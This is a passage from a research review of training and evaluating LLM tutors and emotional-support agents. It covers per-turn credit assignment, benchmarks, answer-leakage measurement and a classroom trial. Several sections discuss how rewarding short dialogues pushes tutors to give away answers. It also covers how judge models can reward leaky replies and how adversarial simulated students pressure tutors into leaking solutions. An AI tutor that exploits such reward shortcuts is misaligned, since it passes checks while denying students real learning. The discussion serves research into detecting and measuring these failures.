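5. After one pass of DPO with β = 0.2, the updated tutor writes new candidates and the process repeats. Shi and colleagues ran two rounds.

They tried two ways of combining the scores. The linear version uses

R = judge's score + λ × long-term score.

The strict version gives a reply a reward of 1 if it beats the candidates' average on both scores, and 0 otherwise. With two candidates, a reply must beat the other one on both scores to get the 1.

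Suppose reply A gets 70 from the judge and leads to success in 6 turns on average, while reply B gets 50 and takes 4 turns. With λ = 5, A scores 70 − 30 = 40 and B scores 50 − 20 = 30, so A is preferred. With λ = 20, the scores are −50 and −30, so B is preferred. The strict version makes no pair because neither reply is better on both measures. In practice, it kept 3,778 pairs, about half of the linear version's 7,106, but the difference in the judge's scores was much clearer.

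The whole method ran on four consumer graphics cards, so a small research group could run it. The table shows results for tutors built on Qwen2.5-7B and tested with the simulated student used in training.

| Tutor | Judge's score for single replies | Success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 52.7 | 75% | 3.5 |
| Untrained, told to ask guiding questions | 68.1 | 38% | 7.7 |
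| Fine-tuned on human replies | 66.2 | 45% | 7.5 |
| Trained with one reward per dialogue | 63.0 | 50% | 6.6 |
| MHPO, linear | 69.9 | 63% | 6.6 |
| MHPO, strict | 72.7 | 60% | 7.1 |

As in the test with a swapped student, "success" means only that the student, whose prompt contains the answer, states it during the conversation, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. The untrained tutor leads on this measure because it tends to give answers away, so a rise from 45% to 63% could mean that the tutor guides better, gives away more answers, or both.

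The judge's score rose along with success, which is some evidence against the second explanation. However, the judge evaluates one reply at a time, at points taken from recorded conversations, so its score doesn't reflect how a lesson develops. Its instructions also reward short replies with rhetorical questions, but a short question can still contain most of the answer. A count of leaked solutions in the full dialogues would be a better check, but the paper doesn't report one.

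Rewarding only the judge's score, with λ = 0, produced a tutor with a high score of 70.7 but a success rate of 40%, no better than before this stage of training. One of the paper's failed dialogues, from a baseline tutor, shows how this can happen. The tutor asks the student why she multiplied the number of meals by the amount of feed, then why she multiplied 3 by 20. Each question looks reasonable alone, but the tutor never addresses her misreading of the problem. Adding the rollouts changed what the tutor learned.

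Linear MHPO's 13-point lead over training on one reward per dialogue is less certain, because each tutor had only 100 test conversations. The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 27 points.

### Does rewarding brevity work better than rewarding success?

Shi and colleagues also replaced the number of turns with the share of rollouts that ended in success. The resulting tutor succeeded in 54% of dialogues, compared with 63% for the tutor rewarded for finishing sooner. They conclude that efficiency is the stronger learning signal and that training a tutor to be efficient is "a shortcut to making it effective".

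The evidence for this is weak. With 100 dialogues each, the 95% interval for the 9-point difference runs from about −5 to 23 points. Even if the difference is real, it may have nothing to do with brevity as a teaching principle.

The number of turns already reflects whether the student succeeded, because a failed rollout runs to the ten-turn limit and a successful one usually stops sooner. It is also a finer measure than success alone. With two rollouts per candidate and a success rate of 45%, the candidates tie on success about 38% of the time. Counting turns breaks many of those ties, which gives training more information.

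The weights may matter even more. Without the long-term score, the preferred and rejected replies differed by an average of 29 points in the judge's score. If the scores enter the formula in their raw units with λ = 20, the success reward adds at most 20 points to the gap between two replies, when one succeeds in both rollouts and the other in neither, so the judge's score would usually determine which reply is preferred. But each turn saved also adds 20 points, so a difference of two turns would outweigh a typical difference in the judge's score. The paper doesn't report a separate weight for the success reward. A fairer test would tune λ separately for each reward, because this one may mostly have compared a weak long-term signal with a strong one.

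Rewarding short dialogues also has an obvious danger, because the quickest way to finish is to tell the student the answer. The training pairs show the pressure building:

| λ | Judge's score, preferred replies | Judge's score, rejected replies | Average turns after preferred replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 | 46.1 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 70.4 | 48.1 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 65.5 | 53.4 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 60.8 | 58.2 | 3.7 |
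| 25 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 3.7 |

At λ = 25, the preferred replies were hardly better than the rejected ones by the judge's standards, so training on the pairs did almost nothing to reinforce asking good questions. The tutor still scored above 68 after training, probably because it started from human teachers' replies and two rounds of DPO didn't move it far from them. More rounds might move it further.

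The length penalty in *PEARL* is safer, because a short bad lesson can't outscore a long good one. The choice of test also affects length. When Macina and colleagues rewarded results on a new problem, their tutor's dialogues got longer, while the tutor rewarded for finishing the current problem learned to finish it sooner. Neither result shows how long a lesson with a child should be.

### Credit from measured changes

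If something measurable changes after every reply, researchers can assign credit to each one without playing out alternatives. The best evidence for this comes from research on emotional support, where a model talks with a simulated person in distress.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, describe a method whose code still carries an earlier name, MAPO. After each reply, a judge model updates three numbers that describe what the user still needs, such as understanding or practical encouragement. Zero on all three means that the user's needs have been met. The reply's immediate credit is the amount by which it reduces the distance to that point:

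credit = √(x² + y² + z²) before the reply − √(x² + y² + z²) after it.

If the numbers go from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3 and the reply earns 2. Rewarding the change rather than the distance avoids marking down a good reply because the user was already very unhappy.

A reply can also help later in the conversation, so the method adds up the credits from that reply to the end, multiplying each later one by a further 0.95. Suppose three replies receive credits of −1, 3 and 1. The first reply's total is −1 + 0.95 × 3 + 0.90 × 1, or about 2.75. A question that briefly makes things worse can therefore still receive positive credit if it allows a better reply next.

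The last step compares each total with the totals at the same turn in other dialogues, and each immediate credit with the credits of all replies in the group, then averages the two results. The same-turn comparison is rough because the third reply in one dialogue may come in a very different situation from the third reply in another. A mediocre reply to a user with a lot of room to improve can score higher than an excellent reply to one who is almost content.

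The table shows scores on EMPA, a benchmark of long support conversations. Each trained result averages three runs.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

GRPO received the same judge's scores as MICA in this experiment, but summed for each dialogue, so the gap between the last two columns comes mostly from how each method divides the credit. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of credit assignment than the tutoring comparisons. The gains were consistent across models and hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues trained with a different judge. But they also built the training environment from EMPA, and MICA's lead over GRPO was only 1 to 3 points on EmoBench and EQ-Bench, two other tests of emotional understanding.

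*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar signal. The simulated user reports changes in its own mood and trust after each reply, so training doesn't need another judge. Qwen3-8B's score rose from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 0 means that the user ends as they began. The baseline is the untrained model, so this gain includes any improvement that ordinary GRPO would have produced.

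Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, rely even less on judges. They train a model to care for people with dementia, using a simulated patient that labels its own behaviour. Fixed rules turn the labels into levels of distress and resistance from 0 to 3. Crying, for instance, means a distress level of 3. A reply earns credit when either level falls. A judge scores each finished dialogue once, so eight dialogues of ten replies take eight runs of the judge, compared with 80 if it scored every reply. A separate check looks for dangerous behaviour.

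Song and colleagues' method, T²-GRPO, adds the credit for each reply to the credit for the whole dialogue. It ranks the dialogues in a group instead of dividing by the standard deviation. Most replies leave the patient's level of distress unchanged, which produces ties, and Song and colleagues say that without ranking, one unusual dialogue would unfairly penalise all the tied ones. Ranking only partly solves this. If distress falls in one of eight dialogues and stays the same in the other seven, the usual method gives the first dialogue +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, while ranking gives +1 and −0.14. The penalty is smaller with ranking, but it is still one seventh of what the first dialogue gains.

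T²-GRPO reached a caregiving score of 0.82, against 0.67 for GRPO and 0.74 for GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. Adding only the per-reply credit to GDPO raised its score to 0.78. T²-GRPO's biggest improvement was on a rubric about the patient's agitation and cooperation, which is close to what the training rewarded. Dangerous behaviour fell from 7.6% of dialogues with GDPO to 2.1% with T²-GRPO, mainly because any dialogue that contained it received a fixed penalty. The penalty applies to every reply in the dialogue, including the safe ones, so the method still assigns equal credit where the stakes are highest.

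### What would change in a student?

In tutoring, the natural measure is how well the student could now do alone. With a frozen simulated student, researchers could pause after each reply, have the student attempt the test problem 16 times, and credit that reply with the change in the solve rate. Six replies would require 96 short solutions and no extra dialogues.

The earlier bracket example shows how such credit would work if the measurement captured the expected final result exactly. The expected result at the start was 0.49. After the tutor's question, it rose to 0.80 if the student spotted the slip and fell to 0.40 if not, so the question would earn +0.31 or −0.09. Since the student spotted the slip 60% of the time, the average credit is 0.6 × 0.31 − 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.15, which is the question's true advantage. But in the 40% of dialogues where the student missed the slip, the credit would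 discourage the question even though it was the better reply.

A real measurement would be worse, because a student's current solve rate isn't the same as the expected final result. A question that exposes a misconception may leave the solve rate unchanged until the tutor deals with the misconception. If the student can still see the tutor's words, stating the answer raises the solve rate the most. Adak and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which frequent rewards are easier to train on but also easier to exploit, while delayed results are closer to what the student learned but noisier and more dependent on the simulator.

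### Comparing the part that went wrong

Another approach applies DPO's comparisons to part of a dialogue. Comparing two whole dialogues discourages every reply in the rejected one, including those that were fine. The better dialogue may also have gone well only because the other speaker behaved differently from the start.

*SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems by comparing segments of conversations. Its models play characters with private goals in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations such as negotiations. When a model does badly, GPT-4o reads the conversation and picks the reply that most needed improving. The model then continues the conversation five times from just before that reply. If the best continuation is better than the original, GPT-4o selects the part that made it better, usually three turns. DPO then trains the model to prefer this segment over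 one of the same length from the failed conversation.

In ordinary DPO, an unknown constant cancels. In the version that Ma and colleagues derive, every turn adds the same unknown constant, so the constants cancel only if both segments have the same number of turns. Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. When the rejected and preferred segments had three turns and one turn respectively, or five and three, the model could no longer hold a normal conversation.

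The table shows how well Llama 3.1 8B achieved its characters' goals, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Training | With a copy of itself | With GPT-4o | With GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 |
| + DPO on one turn | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 |
| + DPO on whole conversations | 8.29 | 8.02 | 7.38 |
| + DPO on segments | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 |

Comparing segments worked best with every partner, though with the two GPT models it beat whole conversations by only 0.11 and 0.15 points. Fixed three-turn segments did slightly better than five-turn ones, so more context doesn't always help.

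The method depends on GPT-4o choosing the right reply. Three of the researchers checked 40 examples and on average judged its choice correct in 27, unclear in 11 and wrong in 2. Choosing could be harder in tutoring. A mistake in a negotiation often shows within a turn or two, but when a tutor explains too much, the conversation may go smoothly and the student may still fail the next problem. A judge might then see nothing wrong with the faulty reply.

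One advantage of segments for tutoring is that a three-turn segment can include both a question and its follow-up, so training strengthens them together. Multi-turn DPO on whole dialogues barely changed the tutor in Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' experiment, so comparing segments from the same starting point would be a sensible next step. Ma and colleagues tested their method only on SOTOPIA.

### Choosing a move before writing the words

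All these methods struggle because a language model can write an almost unlimited number of replies. Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of options in *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*. They compress the conversation into a short description of the student's state and train a policy to choose a high-level teaching action for that state. A language model then writes the reply.

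Using a small set of student states and tutor moves makes credit assignment much easier because the same choices come up often. Suppose there are ten student states and five possible moves, such as asking a question or giving a hint, for a total of 50 combinations. With six replies per dialogue, 2,000 dialogues contain 12,000 choices, an average of 240 per combination. That is just above the 200 or so needed to detect a 10-point difference between two options. Training a policy this small also takes little compute, since the language model itself doesn't have to change.

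Using a summary loses detail. Two students who are both summarized as "stuck after one hint" may have different misconceptions and need different help, but a policy that is given only the summary has to treat them alike. Credit also goes to the kind of move rather than its wording. If the language model writes vague hints, the policy will learn to avoid hints, when it would be better to write clearer ones.

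The workshop version, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, reports that the method improved simulated students' long-term results on school word problems by 50% compared with prompted tutors. The goal was for students to solve the target problem on their own, which is closer to teaching than MHPO's measure of success. But the prompted tutors used no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing among a few moves works better than giving every reply in a dialogue the same credit.

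## Checking the trained tutor over long conversations

The tutors described so far were trained on dialogues of at most about 22 turns, with one simulated student and one judge model that supplied the reward. Before any child uses such a tutor, developers can test it in longer conversations, score it on benchmarks it never trained on, and compare the judge's verdicts with people's. They need all three checks because a tutor can do well on one and badly on another. One model in Macina and colleagues' comparison wrote replies that beat human teachers' 70% of the time, yet it gave away the solution in 98% of its full dialogues.

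### Does the behaviour last?

*Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) directly tests whether a tutor keeps following its instructions. The researchers told four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to tutor in Spanish at beginner, intermediate or advanced level. Each model also played the student, with a separate conversation history. The researchers generated 30 dialogues per model and level, 360 in all. Each dialogue had nine turns and began with the student writing "Hola".

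They then measured how hard the tutor's messages were to read, using formulas based on word and sentence length. On average, the instructions worked. On one scale, where average scores ran from about 70 (harder) to 110 (easier), advanced messages scored 12 to 17 points below beginner ones. But as the conversation went on, messages at every level became longer and harder to read, and the differences between levels shrank. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan call this alignment drift.

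The drift may partly come from the student. Its prompt said only that it was learning Spanish, so a tutor told to teach a beginner was probably talking to a fluent partner. Using harder Spanish with a student who writes well could be sensible. The researchers acknowledge that the student may have influenced the tutor but expect similar results with people. They tested only prompts, so the study doesn't show whether trained habits fade in the same way.

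In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) instead studied how models handle information that arrives gradually. They split tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "3 hours" before it learns about the melting has to replace that answer with the correct one, 5 hours.

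Across 15 models and six kinds of task, the average score was 90% when the model received everything at once and 65% when it received the pieces one at a time. Scores were lower in the conversations even though a model could try again after each new piece and any correct attempt counted. The models' best conversations were only slightly worse than their best single answers, but the gap between their best and worst results was much larger in conversations. Laban and Hayashi found that the models guessed at missing details, answered too early, and then relied on their earlier wrong answers.

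A tutor could make the same mistake about a student. It usually has the whole problem from the start, but it learns what the student misunderstands one message at a time. If it decides too early that the student has forgotten to expand a bracket, it may keep explaining brackets after the student's messages point to something else.

Newer results suggest that the problem remains but that training can reduce it. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), five models still lost between 0.14 and 0.22 when the information came in pieces, and the models with the best single answers did not always lose the least. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are able to do what the user wants but misjudge what that is. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) provides some support for this. Models of 3 to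 14 billion parameters, trained to behave in conversation as they would if they had all the information at once, recovered 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. None of these experiments involved teaching.

### Results by turn number

An average score over a whole conversation can hide when the answers start to get worse. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built on real patients' medical questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 for its first answer to 59.0 for its second. GPT-4o's score also fell sharply at the second answer and then levelled off, while a Llama model's score declined with every answer. A developer would look for different causes for an early drop and a steady decline.

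Scores by turn can also mislead, because fewer conversations reach the later turns. *ThReadMed-QA* had 238 conversations for each of the first three answers but only 40 for the sixth. In tutoring, the conversations that continue are likely to be those in which the student is still stuck. Suppose a tutor leaks in 2% of its replies to students who learn quickly and 6% of its replies to students who struggle. With equal numbers of each, the leakage rate starts at 4%. Once the quick students have finished, it rises to 6%, even though the tutor's behavior hasn't changed.

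One way to detect real drift is to take a late point in a dialogue, summarise the student's situation in a short message, and ask the same tutor to reply. If the tutor leaks after the long conversation but not after the summary, the length of the conversation is probably the cause. If it leaks in both cases, the student's situation is a more likely explanation.

### Longer conversations, or more pressure?

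In *SafeTutors*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) compared single replies with longer conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They defined eleven categories of harm to learning, such as doing the student's thinking or presenting false information. They tested ten open models and GPT-5-mini on 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. Three judge models voted on whether the tutor's behaviour was harmful.

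Their headline result is that pedagogical failures rose from 17.7% with single questions to 77.8% in conversations. This figure covers only one of the eleven categories, the student's relationship with the tutor, rather than bad teaching in general. The category includes trusting the tutor too much, depending on it and becoming emotionally attached to it. Averaged over all the categories, harm rose by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. False or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

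The harm rate of GPT-5-mini, the only proprietary model in the test, rose much more than average in conversations. With single questions, it had the lowest rate in every subject, about 34% when all eleven categories are weighted equally. In conversations, its rate was about 75%, similar to those of the much older open models. A developer who tested only single questions would have thought it far safer than the others.

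The comparison doesn't show that length caused the increase, because the longer conversations also put more pressure on the tutor and used different questions from the single-turn test. Hazra and colleagues wrote the student's messages in advance and made them increasingly manipulative, a technique borrowed from security testing. Running equally long conversations with a cooperative student would help to separate the effect of length from that of pressure. Pressure clearly matters, since Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) found in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* that tutors leak more when a student keeps pressing for the answer.

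A tutor can also keep writing good replies but plan the lesson badly, a weakness that tests limited to one mathematics problem can't reveal. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* tests for it in sessions of up to 100 turns, where the student has to learn the subtopics of a topic such as tariffs and sanctions in a workable order. General-purpose and education-tuned models did poorly on their own. Simulated students mastered the whole topic more often, and in fewer turns, when a small separate policy chose the next subtopic and the language model handled only the conversation.

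### What a benchmark scores

Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) built *MathTutorBench* to test tutoring skills quickly. Some of its nine tasks have checkable answers, such as solving a problem or locating a student's mistake. In the teaching tasks, the model reads a recorded conversation and writes the next reply. A reward model then compares that reply with the human teacher's. This reward model can distinguish expert teachers' replies from novices' with high accuracy. One of the main findings is that models that are good at solving problems are not necessarily good at teaching.

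Testing a single reply has the same limits as per-reply preferences, described earlier. The table combines two results from Macina and colleagues' EDUARDO experiments. The first comes from the reward model and 500 recorded MathDial conversations, each cut off at the human teacher's middle message. The second comes from full dialogues with a simulated student.

| Tutor | Reply beats the human teacher's | Full dialogues with leakage |
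|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 60% | 93% |
| TutorRL-7B | 67% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 70% | 98% |
| EDUARDO-14B | 71% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 82% | 9% |
| EDUARDO-27B | 89% | 9% |

Training cut Qwen3-14B's leakage by two thirds but hardly changed its score for single replies. This may be because a human had already taught the first half of each recorded conversation, whereas in a full dialogue the model had to teach from the start.

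Beating a human reply is also a modest standard. Crowd workers wrote the teachers' messages in MathDial. In the real sessions behind another benchmark, TutorMoments, human tutors told students answers or solved problems with them in about 29% of their moves.

EDUARDO-27B had the highest score on MathDial, but it did not lead on every test. On conversations from the Eedi platform, its replies beat the human tutor's 82% of the time, compared with 84% for the untrained model and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Averaged over MathTutorBench's tests of understanding students and teaching them, EDUARDO-27B scored 0.79 and Gemini 0.80. Gemini also rated the teaching in the MathDial replies, including its own, from 1 to 5. It gave EDUARDO-27B 3.74 and itself 3.85, which reverses the reward model's ranking of the two.

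### Ability and default behaviour

The TutorMoments benchmark comes from Zhang and colleagues' *When Help is Unhelpful*. The counts of teaching moves described earlier also came from that paper's three-message replays of real tutoring sessions. Ai2, the research institute behind the project, argues that most benchmarks reward a fixed behaviour, such as never giving the answer, even when it doesn't suit the student at that point. TutorMoments instead scores how well the tutor's help fits the moment.

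Macina and colleagues ran 100 of these moments with two prompts. One was a plain instruction to tutor, and the other added the benchmark's scoring rubric. Gemini 3.7 Flash played the student and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge. Each cell shows the score with the plain prompt, then with the rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tutor | Gives suitable support | Asks for rigorous thinking | Avoids helping too much |
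|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0.60 → 0.90 | 0.31 → 0.60 | 0.52 → 0.81 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.31 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.40 → 0.79 | 0.71 → 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.83 → 0.98 | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.97 |

With the plain prompt, EDUARDO-27B matched or beat much more expensive models, although differences of a few hundredths mean little with only 100 moments. With the rubric, Claude Opus 4.8's score for rigour nearly doubled, and all three frontier models overtook EDUARDO-27B on two of the three measures. The frontier models could teach in the way the benchmark rewards, but did so much less often without instructions. Training had improved how EDUARDO-27B taught by default, but even at its best it was less rigorous than the frontier models.

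For a developer, the most useful comparison is with the untrained Qwen model. With the rubric in its prompt, it did better on rigour and on not helping too much than the trained model did with the plain prompt. In these short exchanges, a good prompt may therefore achieve about as much as this training, at almost no cost. However, the rubric was also the marking scheme, so the result partly measures whether the model can follow it. Three messages are also too few to show whether a prompt's effect lasts, and the Spanish tutors are a reason to doubt that it does.

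Students would probably also wait less for each reply from the trained tutor. With the plain prompt, EDUARDO-27B used about 155 tokens of hidden reasoning per message, compared with about 370 to 970 for the other models. Training encouraged shorter reasoning by reducing the reward when the reasoning was long.

### One tutor, two leakage rates

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured leakage of 5% to 25% for most of the TutorRL versions they trained with a penalty. Macina and colleagues measured 83% for the released TutorRL-7B. Both groups used the same simulated student and drew their test problems from the same set of 500, so the student and the problem set are unlikely to explain the gap.

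| | Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues | Macina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TutorRL's leakage | 5–25% for most penalised versions | 83% |
| Leakage of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 93% |
| Judge | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| What the judge looks for | The full answer at the start, all the key steps in one message, or a solution that doesn't really involve the student | The answer before the student reaches it, the key method before the student attempts anything, or every step except the arithmetic |
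| Tutor's prompt | Guide the student and never reveal the answer | Also wait for an attempt, and let the student choose the method and the next step |
| Longest dialogue | 16 turns | 22 turns |

Both papers test the same untrained model, but its leakage rate is 29% in one and 93% in the other. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from how the researchers ran and judged the dialogues, not from TutorRL itself. Macina and colleagues don't give the penalty used for the version of TutorRL they tested. That penalty could affect TutorRL's figure but not the untrained model's.

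The definition of leakage probably matters a great deal. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' judge could accept a tutor that revealed the solution gradually while the student took part. Macina and colleagues' rules, which they give for their training judge and presumably also used in testing, count a question as leakage if it performs the key step for the student. The calculator dialogue described earlier would probably fail this stricter test, because the tutor says that the original number must be 9² and leaves the student only the calculation.

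The papers don't show how much of the gap comes from the definition, because the judge, the prompt and the maximum length all changed together. A longer dialogue gives the tutor more opportunities to leak, and TutorRL-7B may do worse with a prompt it didn't train on. Researchers could easily separate the effects of the judge and the definition by having both judges score the same transcripts under both definitions. They would need new dialogues to measure the effects of the prompt and the length.

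TutorRL still leaked less than its starting model in both papers. In Macina and colleagues' test, the 95% intervals are 79–86% for TutorRL-7B and 91–95% for the starting model, so the improvement is probably real, but it is much smaller than the original paper suggests. A leakage rate is hard to interpret without the rate for a familiar model under the same conditions.

### How far to trust a judge

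Judge models make mistakes even when the definition is clear. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025) describes a competition in which teams built systems to assess automatically whether a tutor's reply identifies the student's mistake, locates it, gives guidance and tells the student what to do next. Adak and colleagues conclude from the results that automatic assessment is still imperfect. They also point to evidence that judge models match human labels on some aspects of teaching but not others.

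Narrow questions seem easier to judge. Zhao and colleagues asked only whether a tutor had revealed the final answer, and first searched each reply for the right digits. Their judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. But this figure comes from 30 examples, and the researchers had revised the judge's prompt until agreement was high. Hazra and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76 for their broader categories of harm, but don't make clear whether this is agreement between their two human annotators or between people and the judge models.

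The less often a tutor leaks, the more its measured leak rate depends on the judge's mistakes, even if the judge is fairly accurate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of dialogues with a leak and wrongly flags 5% of those without one. If a tutor leaks in 5% of its dialogues, the judge will flag about 9%, and more than half of those will be false alarms. If another tutor leaks in half of its dialogues, the judge will flag 47.5%, which is close to the true rate.

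Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Macina and colleagues did not use their Gemini judge in the reward, but on TutorMoments, Gemini models also served as the student and two of the tutors.

### An order for the checks

A developer could begin with the automatic checks and then ask teachers to read the transcripts.

1. **Report results by turn number.** The dialogues should run well past the length used in training, with some cooperative students and some who keep asking for the answer. For each turn, the developer should report the leakage rate and the number of dialogues still running, separately for students who learn quickly and slowly.

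2. **Change the student and the judge.** Neither should come from the model families used in training. The untrained tutor should go through the same test, so that a high or low leakage rate has something to be compared with. Two judges should read the same transcripts, and a large disagreement between them is a reason to look at the definition of leakage before looking at the tutor.

3. **Put leakage beside gain.** The student should attempt a new problem with the tutor's words hidden. High gain with high leakage suggests that the tutor is doing the work, while low leakage with little gain suggests that it isn't helping. Gain alone isn't enough, since the EDUARDO tests found similar gains for tutors that leaked constantly and tutors that rarely did.

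4. **Have teachers read whole transcripts.** They should read a random sample of the dialogues that the judge accepted as well as those it rejected, since only the accepted ones can reveal leaks that the judge missed. If they read 60 accepted dialogues and find no leak, the true rate among accepted dialogues is probably below 5%. They should also solve each problem themselves, so that they notice when a patient tutor has guided the student to a wrong answer, as in the calculator dialogue.

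## What trials with real students show

A tutor can pass automatic tests and expert review even if no one has learned anything from it. In their October 2026 review, Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies of conversational tutors. Of these, 77 evaluated teaching quality and 15 trained a tutoring policy, but only 10 measured learning in real people.

The review sorts the evidence into five levels and counts each study once, at the highest level it reaches.

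| Level | Strongest evidence in the study | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One component works, or single replies look right | 12 |
| 2 | The teaching meets pedagogical standards | 49 |
| 3 | Later behaviour or success on a task | 17 |
| 4 | Real people learned something | 9 |
| 5 | They could use it on new material, or still knew it after a delay | 1 |

The levels rank studies by how much they can show about learners, regardless of how well they were carried out. A poorly run school trial can reach level 4, but even a careful experiment with a simulated student can't. The low numbers don't mean the other studies failed, since a paper about predicting students' mistakes, for example, has no reason to run a trial. But even among the 34 studies that report some outcome for a learner or a task, only one reaches level 5.

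A trial tests a training method only if that method is the difference between the randomised groups. Most trials with real students compare something else, such as a tutor with no tutor, so they give only indirect evidence about whole-dialogue training.

### Training the order of problems

Only one study in the review's discussion both trains a policy and measures what people learned. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was prompted to withhold answers until the student had made a real effort. The researchers randomised only how the practice problems were sequenced. Half the students worked through a fixed sequence, from easy to hard within each of ten modules. For the other half, an algorithm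 chose the difficulty of the next problem from four levels, so the trial optimised the order of the problems rather than the tutor's replies.

The algorithm describes a student's mastery of a module with three numbers: how well the student performs at the start, the highest level they could reach by doing every problem, and how fast they improve. It can't observe these numbers directly, so it uses a technique called particle filtering, which keeps a set of possible students, each with its own three numbers and a probability. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student needed and how productive the chat was. The algorithm then raises the probability of each possible student whose numbers fit those estimates.

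Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm considers only two possible students, a fast learner and a slow one, and thinks them equally likely. The fast learner has a 0.2 probability of needing more than three serious attempts at a hard problem, and the slow learner has a 0.6 probability. If the student needs four attempts, the probability that they are the fast learner falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

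This can change which problem comes next. Suppose another hard problem would raise a fast learner's mastery by 0.10 and a slow learner's by 0.01, while a medium problem would raise them by 0.05 and 0.04. Before the four attempts, the hard problem had the higher expected gain, 0.055 against 0.045. After them, the medium problem has the higher expected gain, 0.043 against 0.033.

The real algorithm plans further ahead. It samples many sequences of difficulty levels, simulates how much the student would learn from each, and gives the student a problem at the first level of the best sequence. After the student solves it, the algorithm plans again.

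This planning also relies on a simulated student, but the student is a formula with a few numbers rather than a language model playing a child. Chung and colleagues calibrated the formula on a pilot course the previous summer. It can't hold a conversation and only has to predict how practice changes performance, which is the property with the least evidence in language-model students.

The approach is much older than chatbots. In 1994, Corbett and Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing, which estimates from right and wrong answers whether a student has learned a skill. In 2000, Beck, Woolf and Beal built a model from records of past students, used reinforcement learning to derive a teaching policy from it, and tested the policy with real students. A 2019 review by Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, *Where's the Reward?*, found that reinforcement learning had been most successful at sequencing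 instruction when it was constrained by theories of learning. Chung and colleagues add that most earlier experiments changed several things at once or used weak comparisons. Tracking only right and wrong answers also works badly for programming. Beginners rarely get code right the first time, often because of a typing slip, so knowledge tracing would estimate that they never learn.

In June 2025, students sat a written exam in person, without any devices. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 who had enrolled, excluding those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or weren't comparable with the standard programme. Dropout didn't differ significantly between the groups. Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.28.

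This is a real gain on an unaided exam months into a course, which hardly any other study in the field has shown. Its size is less certain. If the true effect is 0.15, a trial this precise would reach statistical significance only about 60% of the time, and when a trial with limited power does reach significance, its estimate tends to be too high. Chung and colleagues say 0.15 may equal six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion uses benchmarks for general schooling, so it is a loose guide to a Python exam.

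The benefit seems to have gone mostly to beginners, who gained 0.215, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing (0.008). Students with the adaptive sequence completed nearly the same number of problems as those without it, but spent more time and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, this extra engagement accounted for almost the whole gain, though the researchers didn't randomise engagement and don't treat the analysis as proof of cause.

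Students with the adaptive sequence also used the chatbot better, according to a language-model judge, asking for explanations more and for answers less. Both groups had the same chatbot, so the difficulty of the problems can change the conversation even when the tutor's policy stays fixed. A tutor trained on dialogues about one problem at a time has no control over that difficulty.

### Training the choice of prompt

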